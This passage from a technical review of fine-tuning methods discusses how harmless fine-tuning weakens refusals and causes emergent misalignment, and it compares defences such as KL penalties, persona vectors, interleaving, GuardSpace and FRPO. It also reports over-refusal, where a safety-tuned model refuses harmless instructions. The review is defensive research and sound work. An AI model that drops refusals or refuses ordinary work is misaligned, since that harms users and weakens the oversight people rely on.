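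Scaling can also correct an imbalance between layers. OFT had rotated Qwen's later layers much more than its early ones. Huang and colleagues reduced every layer's update to the strength of the weakest one, which avoids a search for α. The scaled model scored 47.83 on mathematics and 46.86 on the general tests. For medicine, the same scaling raised the target score from 48.6 to 49.8 and the general score from 42.4 to 47.8.

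The same adjustment helped LoRA at rank 8, raising its mathematics score from 42.47 to 44.93 and its general score from 39.22 to 43.11. This closed more than half the gap with the unadjusted OFT model on both measures, so much of that gap reflected how far each method had moved the weights. With both methods adjusted, OFT still led by 2.9 points on mathematics and 3.8 on the general tests.

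## Keeping safety behaviour through later fine-tuning

General ability, which PEFT-Arena measures, is a poor guide to safety. A fine-tuned model can still solve mathematics problems and follow instructions but start answering requests it used to refuse, even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless datasets. Originally, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. It complied after LoRA training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, but still refused when given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead.

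The other models followed much the same pattern. Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. Dolly, a similar dataset, did so in 18 of 21 runs, and a set of coding instructions in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions had little effect, except that mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. A plausible reason is that instruction datasets contain examples of compliance with all sorts of requests, many phrased like the ones the model should refuse, while mathematics problems look quite different from those requests.

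Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. On the three instruction datasets, Llama's compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% with LoRA, and to between 54% and 84% with full fine-tuning. But each method used only one learning rate, which may explain part of the gap. Runs that differed only in their random seed had compliance rates a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26, so a difference of a few points between two single runs means little.

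### What a model with weakened refusals has lost

The model might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but refuse less often. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. They fitted the probes to each base model, froze them and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text between the request and the answer.

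At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, however, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the other models. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed where they were. Models whose compliance had risen more kept less of the separation (a rank correlation of −0.87).

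So these models probably still recognised harmful requests, but they seem to have lost part of the link between recognising harm and refusing. Fine-tuning probably affects the second position because every training example teaches the model how to begin an answer there. Probes for request length, an unrelated property, also weakened at this position, but their weakening tracked the loss of refusals much less closely.

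A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues did not restore the lost separation to see whether refusals returned. Their harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so the probes may have partly detected differences in style. The contrast between the two positions still held for requests from new sources, although the probes were less accurate on those to begin with.

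### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, some narrow training makes models behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that they also gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour outside the subject of the training data that does not come from a loss of ability. By this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice isn't showing emergent misalignment just because it gives more bad medical advice.

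Training very few parameters can cause emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that produced it with rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A rank-1 update can push a layer's output in only one direction, but that may be enough if the direction corresponds to a general trait. Several studies have found such directions in models' activations.

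A small change to the weights isn't necessarily safer. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model needs a smaller change in its weights to become generally misaligned than to misbehave only on the narrow task, and that general misalignment is also more stable. If so, a penalty on distance from the starting weights, such as L2-SP, could favour general misalignment, which is more dangerous than the narrow kind.

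### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues compared defences a company could use when it lets customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 32-billion-parameter version with rank-32 LoRA on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. Each run used 5,400 examples. They judged each defence by whether it prevented broad misalignment and whether the model could still learn the narrow behaviour in the data, learn harmless tasks and give coherent answers.

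Kaczér and colleagues included the second criterion because they wanted a defence that would still let customers train unusual but relatively harmless behaviour. The criterion looks odd here because few people want a model that gives bad medical advice. A company that would rather not let customers train such models might prefer a defence that fails it.

They tested five kinds of defence:

- A KL penalty towards the base model, computed on the training data.
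- LDIFS, the penalty on changes in internal activations.
- Persona vectors. During training, this method adds a direction associated with "evil" answers to the model's activations, so the weights have less need to move that way. The direction is absent when people use the model.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and leaves the instruction out afterwards.
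- Interleaving, which mixes ordinary instructions and good answers into the training data.

For interleaving, Kaczér and colleagues tried random examples and also a way of selecting useful ones. They computed the loss on each candidate answer under the aligned model and under several deliberately misaligned ones, then ranked the candidates by

(misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

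where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that misaligned models find much less natural. Many of the top answers were refusals, which tended to make the trained model incoherent, so the final version, Interleaving++, filters them out. None of the misaligned models used for ranking had trained on the dataset under test.

The table gives results for the smaller model. The first three columns show percentages averaged over the four harmful datasets. The last two show accuracy on harmless tasks: algebra in which the operators have swapped meanings, and questions in Faroese.

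| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | Narrow misbehaviour | Swapped operators | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
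| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

Kaczér and colleagues say that persona vectors and the KL penalty each cut broad misalignment by about 95%, though their figures for the four datasets average 96.6% for persona vectors and 91.5% for KL. Interleaving++ cut it by 94.3% with only 5% extra data. They rank Interleaving++ best overall because it was the only one of the three methods that left both the narrow behaviour and the harmless tasks unaffected.

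That ranking depends on the second and third criteria. On the 32-billion-parameter model, broad misalignment averaged 30.3% without a defence, 4.5% with Interleaving++, 2.8% with KL and 0.6% with persona vectors. Another interleaving variant, which used the base model's own answers to randomly chosen prompts, did nearly as well as Interleaving++ on misalignment (5.1%) and produced far fewer incoherent answers (1.8% against 7.7%). This fits the earlier evidence that training on a model's own answers protects its abilities. A natural next step would be to combine these answers with the selection method.

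The LDIFS result provides little evidence about activation penalties in general, because the penalty was probably too weak to restrain training. LDIFS hardly changed any of the results, including how well the model learned the narrow behaviour, and penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 all had similar effects.

Persona vectors failed in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training improved a 3-billion-parameter model from 66% to 91% on school mathematics, but adding the vector at the strength used in the other tests reduced its accuracy to 38%. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it writes under the vector's influence. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 lowered the final score only to 88%, and interleaving did not lower it.

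### Why KL can block learning and why its protection can fade

With the KL penalty, the model learned ordinary algebra but almost none of the problems with swapped operators. The base model rarely gives the answers those problems require, so learning them incurs a large penalty. The Faroese answers were phrases copied from a passage in the prompt, so the base model may have given them a fair probability even though its own answers never matched them exactly.

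But the penalty's weight, 0.1, doesn't fully explain scores near zero. Suppose the base model is certain of the old answer and the training data always gives a new one. With q as the probability of the new answer, the SFT loss plus a forward KL penalty is

−log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 1/1.1, or about 91%. With reverse KL, and a base probability of one in a million for the new answer, the best value of q is still about 69%. With enough training, the model should therefore have learned the new rules. The software may have summed the penalty over tokens but averaged the main loss, which would make the penalty's effective weight much larger, or the penalty may have slowed learning too much for a short run. A lower weight might have allowed learning and still given some protection.

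The protection from a KL penalty may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues report that, in experiments by Soligo and colleagues, models trained with the penalty became broadly misaligned after very little further training without it. The penalty constrains the model only while it is part of the loss, so later training can still produce broad misalignment if that remains the easiest way to fit the data. A company that controls all the fine-tuning can keep the penalty on, but it can't make someone who downloads the weights use it.

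### Penalties on the words of a refusal

A narrower penalty might protect refusals without constraining the rest of the model's behaviour. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced PACT, which applies the KL penalty only to tokens associated with safe answers. To find these tokens, the researchers had an aligned model answer harmful prompts and measured how much more probable each token was, on average, under that model than under its pretrained version. The top ten tokens included "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and a comma.

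Wang and colleagues tested this by directly changing the probabilities of 50 such tokens. A Qwen model complied with 33.5% of harmful prompts normally, 0.5% when they boosted the tokens and 41.5% when they blocked them. Doing the same to random tokens made almost no difference. Boosting the tokens is enough to produce refusals, but blocking them raised compliance by only eight percentage points, so the model could often avoid complying without them. They appear to have used the pretrained version of the model here, so the result may not show how much an aligned model depends on these tokens.

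During fine-tuning, PACT takes the reference model's probabilities for the chosen tokens, gives more weight to those most associated with safety, and rescales them to add up to one. It then penalises the fine-tuned model for departing from this distribution. Harmful training examples can distort the reference probabilities, because the reference model is less likely to refuse once its input includes the start of a harmful answer. PACT therefore also computes the probabilities without the user's prompt and mixes the two sets.

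Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a simpler method, safety token regularisation. It penalises squared changes in the logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities) of a few words such as "I", "cannot" and "can't":

L_new + λ · average over positions of Σₖ (ℓ_base,ₖ − ℓ_new,ₖ)²

where ℓₖ is the logit of safety token k. In one comparison, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with rank-32 adapters. The share of harmful responses rose from 0% to 31.7% with plain LoRA but stayed at 0% with a penalty on "I" alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 14.5% with LoRA and 1.5% with the penalty.

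Neither penalty guarantees a refusal. If the only possible first words are "I", with a logit of 5, and "Sure", with a logit of 2, the model starts with "I" 95% of the time. Raising the logit of "Sure" to 8 in training reduces that to 5%, but Bach and Tran's penalty stays at zero because the logit of "I" has not changed. PACT could miss a similar drop if it also rescales the fine-tuned model's probabilities to add up to one. Cutting the probabilities of "I" and "cannot" from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.06 and 0.02 would then leave their ratio, and so the penalty, unchanged.

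Both methods seem to help, even with harmful training data. Wang and colleagues report that with PACT, models from four families complied with 5.8% to 9.3% of the requests in one harmful test set and 13.5% to 29.5% in another, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. When Bach and Tran trained Llama-2 only on harmful examples, 62.3% of its responses were harmful with LoRA and none were with their penalty. But they generally used larger penalty weights for risky datasets, which requires knowing in advance that a dataset is risky. For Alpaca, they also don't report how well the models learned the training data, and a penalty strong enough to prevent learning would preserve refusals too.

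### Keeping updates away from safety directions

Weight constraints can protect safety behaviour much as OPLoRA protects the strongest directions of the weights, but the directions are chosen by running harmful prompts through the model. SaLoRA removes the part of an adapter's output that lies along the features these prompts activate. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GuardSpace, which works on the input side instead.

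GuardSpace collects a layer's inputs for several hundred harmful prompts as the columns of a matrix X. It builds a projection P that removes every direction found in X, so PX = 0. The fine-tuned layer is

W′ = W + (B*A* − BA)P

where BA is the adapter at the start of training and B*A* is the adapter at the end. For the sampled inputs, W′X = WX, so the layer responds exactly as before, whatever the adapter has learned. GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the components of W that matter least for these prompts.

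The exact guarantee requires X to leave some directions unused. Zhang and colleagues used 520 prompts, and a layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 input dimensions. At an average of eight tokens per prompt, X would have 4,160 columns, which could be enough to cover every direction. P would then be zero and the adapter could learn nothing. Since the adapters did learn, either the inputs were concentrated in fewer directions, or the software treated small components as zero, which would make the protection approximate. A new harmful prompt gets full protection only if its activations lie within the sampled directions.

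The results are nevertheless strong. After training on mathematics data that included 10% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 56.0% of test prompts with LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace, compared with 2.4% before training. GuardSpace also had the higher mathematics score, 28.0% compared with 23.8%. Removing the projection raised the share of harmful responses to 52.0%, while removing the special starting point raised it only to 5.2%. As with MiLoRA, the adapter's starting point does not limit how training then changes it. When GuardSpace used 120 prompts, the harmful share was 24.8%, and with more than about 220 it levelled off at 4% to 6%.

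A separate group, Li, Liu and colleagues, tested SaLoRA in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). They trained two small models on 5,000 Alpaca examples, either all harmless or with 5% replaced by harmful ones. The table shows what percentage of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model and data | Before training | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmless | 82 | 95 | 99 |
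| Qwen3-4B, harmless | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 5% harmful | 82 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B, 5% harmful | 100 | 6 | 12 |

Li and colleagues' results on harmless data are weak evidence for their conclusion that SaLoRA suits harmless fine-tuning, because plain LoRA caused almost no loss of refusals there and increased them on Llama. The difference between scores of 95 and 99 is only four requests. Bach and Tran's comparison is more informative because plain LoRA caused damage that SaLoRA could prevent. At rank 32, 31.7% of Llama-2's responses were harmful with LoRA and 4.4% with SaLoRA. When the training data included harmful examples, SaLoRA gave only slight protection.

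GuardSpace looks much better than SaLoRA on harmful data, but the two results come from different models, datasets and tests, and Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons don't include SaLoRA. If the difference is real, it may be because SaLoRA still lets a harmful prompt change the layer's output in directions outside the protected features, while GuardSpace blocks the adapter's whole response to the prompts it sampled.

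These experiments used LoRA, its variants or full fine-tuning, so they provide no direct evidence on how OFT affects refusals or emergent misalignment. OFT preserves the angles between neurons, but a layer's response to a harmful request can still change. COFT would limit that change, but a small change may be enough to cause emergent misalignment. A useful test would be to train one model with OFT and another with LoRA on Kaczér and colleagues' datasets until both had learned the narrow behaviour equally well, then compare their broad misalignment.

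### Preparing a model for later training

All of these methods work only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses them. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead try to make the original model harder to damage. Their method, FRPO, changes the reinforcement learning stage that teaches safe behaviour. It maximises the lowest average reward among all models within a given KL divergence of the current one, whereas ordinary training maximises the current model's own average reward. The nearby models stand in for those that later fine-tuning might produce.

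Training cannot try every nearby model, but this worst case has a simpler form. Leaving out the usual KL penalty towards the reference model, FRPO maximises

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where r is the reward for an answer, E is the average over the model's answers and λ sets how much low rewards count. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9. With λ = 0.2, however, it scores only 0.45, while the first still scores 0.8. The second model is more fragile because later training only has to make its existing bad answers more common. As λ grows, the objective approaches the ordinary average.

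Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety during later fine-tuning, whether by SFT or reinforcement learning, and added no computation. It also helped preserve other abilities. After training on mathematics and then on code, the FRPO models kept 22% higher accuracy on mathematics than the GRPO models.

FRPO learns from answers the model generates, so it has little to correct if harmful answers are too rare to appear in the samples. Sabbaghi and colleagues also set λ by hand in practice, so training doesn't guarantee safety within any chosen KL distance, and a determined user can train a model well beyond that distance. In the researchers' experiments with ordinary GRPO models, safety kept falling as KL from the starting model grew, though larger models lost less.

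### Whether more refusals mean better alignment

A model with a high refusal rate may no longer be useful. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on examples of safe responses to harmful requests. Full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.05%, but it also reduced the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 54.5% to 9.3%. That score is far below chance, so the model was probably failing to answer rather than lacking the knowledge. Mou and colleagues inspected such models and found that they often refused harmless instructions. With LoRA, the jailbreak success rate was slightly higher, at 0.45%, but the MMLU score was 53.5%, a much better result overall.

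The measured refusal rate also depends heavily on which harmful requests are used. In three of their experiments, Li and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused before any attack or further training. It refused 82% of requests in the SaLoRA test, 74% in another test and at most 2% of a set of jailbreaks. A claim that a method "preserves refusals" therefore means little unless it reports the test set and the refusal rate before training.

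Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the choice of test set can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model more or less safe. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections. After Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics, it gave harmful responses less often than before on one collection and more often on another. The result can also depend on the measure. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, it complied with more unsafe requests, but a second judge rated fewer of its responses harmful.

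The most serious problem was incoherence. After training on multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, Qwen models often answered safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The most accurate Qwen3-8B model's harmful-response rate rose from 6.8% before training to 35.8% after, but much of that increase may be due to Llama Guard's misclassifications. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores to reveal incoherent answers. Some of the GuardSpace results should be checked this way, because two of the three tasks were text classification, which also trains a model to give very short answers.

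Kaczér and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting an answer as misaligned only if the judge also finds it coherent. However, a defence could then lower the misalignment rate by making answers incoherent. That doesn't explain why KL regularisation and persona vectors succeeded, since both made answers more coherent.

The length of training can also change the result. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved, while accuracy on the new task usually kept rising. Cao and colleagues trained on only 1,600 examples, so they may have measured refusals near the lowest point. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should first choose settings by accuracy on the new task, as a real user would, and then measure safety.

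They applied this rule to SafeLoRA, which projects a finished LoRA update towards the difference between a model's aligned and pretrained weights. With Llama-3.2-1B on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA model gave fewer harmful responses than the most accurate LoRA model (8.3% compared with 10.8%) but was eight points less accurate. SafeLoRA was better on both measures with Qwen3-4B on mathematics and worse on both with Qwen3-8B on science.

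A single overall rate of emergent misalignment can hide very different kinds of behaviour. The usual test asks only a few questions; Kaczér and colleagues used eight, each in three formats. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark with 3,202 items that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They compare each fine-tuned model with the model it started from and, for twelve of their thirteen datasets, with a model trained on the same prompts but good answers. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed considerably in which behaviours had become worse. A defence could therefore lower the overall rate substantially and still leave the most dangerous behaviour largely unchanged.

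## How claims of parameter efficiency are tested

Papers on weight constraints often present a small number of trainable parameters as an advantage in itself. Yang and colleagues, for example, write in their 2024 abstract that RoPO aligns a model with human preferences and keeps its expressive capacity with 0.0086% of the trainable parameters. The figure is correct, but a developer can't use it to work out how much memory and time training takes, or how much storage the result needs. A method can use little of one of these resources and a lot of another.

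### What a small parameter count saves

In ordinary training with 32-bit numbers, each trainable weight takes up 16 bytes: four for the weight, four for its gradient and eight for two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. A frozen weight takes only four, so freezing a model with 3.2 billion weights should save about 39 gigabytes. *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar saving on Llama-3.2-3B, where full fine-tuning needed 69.0 gigabytes and LoRA at rank 8 needed 32.2.

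Shrinking the adapter further saves almost no memory. At rank 8, LoRA's 12.2 million trainable parameters in this model take up only 0.2 gigabytes. At rank 1 it has 1.5 million, and the measured memory was 32.0 gigabytes.

Wu and colleagues' own method, PSOFT, can use even fewer. It rotates the weights only within their r strongest singular directions:

W′ = A · diag(α) · R · diag(β) · B + W_rest

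The frozen matrices A and B hold the r strongest components of W, and W_rest holds the others. Training changes only the small rotation R and the scaling vectors α and β, which together have r(r − 1)/2 + 2r trainable parameters. At r = 1, there are two parameters for each of the model's 196 matrices, or 392 in all. Training them on common-sense questions took 31.5 gigabytes of memory and 50 minutes, and average accuracy was 27.1%. At r = 256, training 6.5 million parameters took 34.5 gigabytes and 47 minutes, and average accuracy was 75.0%. The smaller adapter therefore used 3 gigabytes less memory but saved no time and lost most of the benefit of training.

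File size follows the parameter count more closely. At two bytes per number, the rank-8 LoRA adapter takes up 24 megabytes, and the whole model takes up 6.4 gigabytes. Shrinking the adapter from 24 megabytes to 1 megabyte matters mainly to a company that stores thousands of adapters, or that keeps many in memory alongside one copy of the base model, as Thinking Machines describes.

Some adapters also need more than their trained parameters to work. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that methods such as PiSSA alter the frozen weights before training, so the finished adapter does not work with the original model unless the software repeats the alteration. PSOFT also needs the matrices A and B. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix at r = 46, it trains 1,127 parameters, but A and B contain 70,656 values that the software must either save or recompute from the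 base model.

To compare training time, Thinking Machines counted the multiplications needed for an N by N weight matrix. For each token, full fine-tuning needs about N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the weight gradient but adds 6Nr for its own two matrices, where r is their rank. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. At this N, the saving disappears when the rank reaches about 683.

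By contrast, He and colleagues state that LoRA adds computation during training. It does add two matrix products, but by Thinking Machines' count, these require much less computation at ordinary ranks than the gradient LoRA skips. A LoRA step can still be slow on a single GPU, probably because GPUs handle small matrix products inefficiently. Measured training times are therefore more useful than either count of computation.

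### Orthogonal methods that need more memory than LoRA

Wu and colleagues compared the peak memory use of several methods on DeBERTaV3-base, a small language model, and on Llama-3.2-3B, using a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory for Llama. The table gives trainable parameters in millions and peak memory in gigabytes. GOFT is the method built from Givens rotations.

| Method | DeBERTa parameters | DeBERTa memory | Llama parameters | Llama memory |
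|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 184 | 5.9 | 3,210 | 69.0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.33 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 32.2 |
| DoRA, rank 8 | 1.41 | 5.8 | 12.9 | 43.4 |
| OFTv2, blocks of 32 | 1.29 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 35.2 |
| BOFT | 1.41 | 6.3 | 3.76 | over 80 |
| GOFT | 0.08 | 18.5 | 0.75 | over 80 |
| PSOFT | 0.08 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 36.2 |

On DeBERTa, GOFT had a sixteenth as many trainable parameters as LoRA but needed four times as much memory as LoRA and three times as much as full fine-tuning. On Llama, neither GOFT nor BOFT fitted on the GPU, although both had far fewer trainable parameters than LoRA.

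The extra memory goes on activations. To compute gradients, training has to keep many of the intermediate results from each layer. GOFT passes every input through a chain of sparse rotations and keeps the result of each one. Wu and colleagues estimate how much each method adds in one transformer layer, in bytes, for b sequences of s tokens and a model of width h:

- LoRA: 24bsr
- BOFT with m factors: 36mbsh
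- GOFT: 36bsh · log₂ h

In a model with a width of 4,096, LoRA at rank 8 adds 192 bytes of memory per token in each layer, BOFT with two factors adds about 295,000, and GOFT adds about 1.8 million. The total added memory grows with the batch size and the length of the text, while the number of trainable parameters stays the same.

Long chains also take time. When Wu and colleagues adapted only Llama's query, key and value matrices, PSOFT finished in 57 minutes. BOFT took about twice as long and GOFT three and a half times as long.

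Orthogonal fine-tuning does not always need this much memory. OFTv2 needed the same memory as LoRA on DeBERTa, 3 gigabytes more on Llama and 2.2 gigabytes less on an image classifier. RoPO's 2024 version uses four sparse matrices whatever the model's width, so it should avoid the worst of GOFT's growth. But Yang and colleagues support their claim of efficient training with parameter counts rather than measurements of memory or time, and the GOFT results show that parameter counts alone are not enough.

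### Counting the parameters in RoPO

For a matrix with d inputs and n outputs, the 2024 version of RoPO trains 2(d − 1) rotation angles and n lengths. Yang and colleagues applied it to the query and value matrices. In each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, the query matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The value matrix has 4,096 inputs but only 1,024 outputs, because several query heads share each set of values. The count is then

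query: 2 × 4,095 + 4,096 = 12,286

value: 2 × 4,095 + 1,024 = 9,214

total: 32 × (12,286 + 9,214) = 688,000

The trained parameters amount to 0.0086% of the model's 8.03 billion weights. For comparison, the same percentage can be calculated for LoRA, which trains r(d + n) parameters per matrix.

| Adapter on the query and value matrices | Trainable parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 425,984 | 0.0053% |
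| RoPO | 688,000 | 0.0086% |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 851,968 | 0.0106% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 1,703,936 | 0.0212% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 6,815,744 | 0.0849% |

RoPO's percentage of trainable parameters is tiny mostly because it compares an adapter with full fine-tuning, and LoRA at rank 1 would have an even smaller percentage. Yang and colleagues used LoRA baselines at ranks 4 and 16, which have 2.5 and 9.9 times as many trainable parameters as RoPO. RoPO did better than both, but these results don't show how LoRA would perform at rank 1 or 2.

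The baselines suggest that parameter count was not what limited LoRA's score. Averaged over two models and three benchmarks, LoRA's length-weighted score was 12.4 at rank 4 and 13.2 at rank 16. DoRA, which also has trainable lengths, averaged 14.6 at rank 4. Adding about 164,000 lengths therefore coincided with a larger gain than adding 5.1 million parameters by raising the rank. RoPO also trains lengths, so a low-rank baseline of equal size should train them too.

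### When equal counts are not equal budgets

OFT and LoRA can have almost the same number of trainable parameters in one matrix and quite different numbers in another. For a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix, such as a query matrix in Qwen2.5-7B, OFT with blocks of 32 has 3,584 × 31/2 = 55,552 trainable parameters. LoRA at rank 8 has 8 × (3,584 + 3,584) = 57,344, about 3% more.

However, OFT's parameter count depends only on the number of inputs, while LoRA's depends on the number of both inputs and outputs. The feed-forward part of each Qwen layer ends with a matrix that has 18,944 inputs and 3,584 outputs. For this matrix, OFT trains 293,632 parameters and LoRA trains 180,224. If the inputs and outputs were swapped, LoRA would still train 180,224 parameters, but OFT would train only 55,552.

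Adding up the parameters for every matrix in the model gives the same totals as PEFT-Arena, 17.6 million for OFT and 20.2 million for LoRA. But OFT has 47% of its parameters in the final feed-forward matrices, compared with 25% for LoRA. A difference in results between the two methods could come partly from where their parameters are.

Wu and colleagues' formula for BOFT counts every stored entry of a block, including the redundant ones. In the Llama comparison, only about 1.5 million of BOFT's 3.76 million parameters, including the scaling factors for the outputs, are independent.

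Another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that the result of a comparison can depend on whether rank or parameter count is held equal. They compared PSOFT without its scaling vectors, which restricts the small matrix R to a rotation, with a version that lets R take any values. At rank 248, the rotation scored 61.2% on school mathematics and the unrestricted matrix 61.3%, but the rotation had half as many parameters. Raising the rotation's rank to 352 made the parameter counts equal and brought its score to 62.8%. Orthogonality barely changed the score at equal rank, but it gave an advantage at equal parameter count because it allowed a higher rank. All of these scores measure performance on the target task, so they don't show whether the rotation preserved more of what the model already knew.

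### How many parameters a task needs

Thinking Machines tested how large an adapter has to be. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning data with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. At high ranks, the loss followed the same curve as in full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, and this slowdown came sooner at smaller ranks.

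A rough calculation suggests how much text a small adapter can memorise. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary training text takes about one bit per token. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix in Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million parameters in total, so they could memorise about 6 million tokens, or 12,000 answers of 500 tokens each. Learning a general skill from those answers should take less capacity than memorising them, but how much less is unknown.

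Reinforcement learning needs far less adapter capacity. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides at most one bit of information, whether the answer was right, the whole run provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter should have ample capacity for that, and in their tests it matched full fine-tuning.

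Preference data may also contain little enough information for a small adapter to store. A label marking which of two answers is better carries at most one bit, so a million labels carry at most a million bits. By the same estimate of about two bits per parameter, RoPO's 688,000 parameters could store 1.4 million bits. The model may also absorb information from the answers themselves during DPO training, so the comparison is less exact than for reinforcement learning. Still, many kinds of very small adapters could plausibly learn preferences well, whether or not they rotate the weights.

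The position of the parameters also mattered in these experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on only the attention matrices at rank 256 did worse than adapters on only the feed-forward matrices at rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not improve results further. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on the alignment tax, however, feed-forward adapters needed a very high rank unless the attention layers had adapters too. The best position probably depends on the model and the training method.

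This affects the comparison with RoPO. Yang and colleagues' parameter counts imply that their LoRA baselines are on the query and value matrices as well. Using the same matrices is fair in one sense, but they may be a poor place for LoRA. A stronger baseline would put the same number of parameters wherever LoRA works best.

### The learning rate can decide the ranking

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined how 64 papers on LoRA variants had chosen their settings. Of these, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one varied the learning rate, batch size and rank.

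Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants, including PiSSA, MiLoRA and DoRA, and tuned the learning rate for each. On Qwen3-0.6B, the ten methods' best mathematics scores were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. They repeated the test with LoRA and four of the variants on three larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, where the gaps between the best scores ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points.

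Their results for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics show how testing at a single learning rate can be misleading. Each score below is the average accuracy of three runs with a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

A paper that used a learning rate of 0.0002 for both methods would report that PiSSA leads LoRA by 3.1 points, while one that used 0.0011 would report that LoRA leads by 4.3 points. When each method uses its best learning rate, they differ by only 0.2 points.

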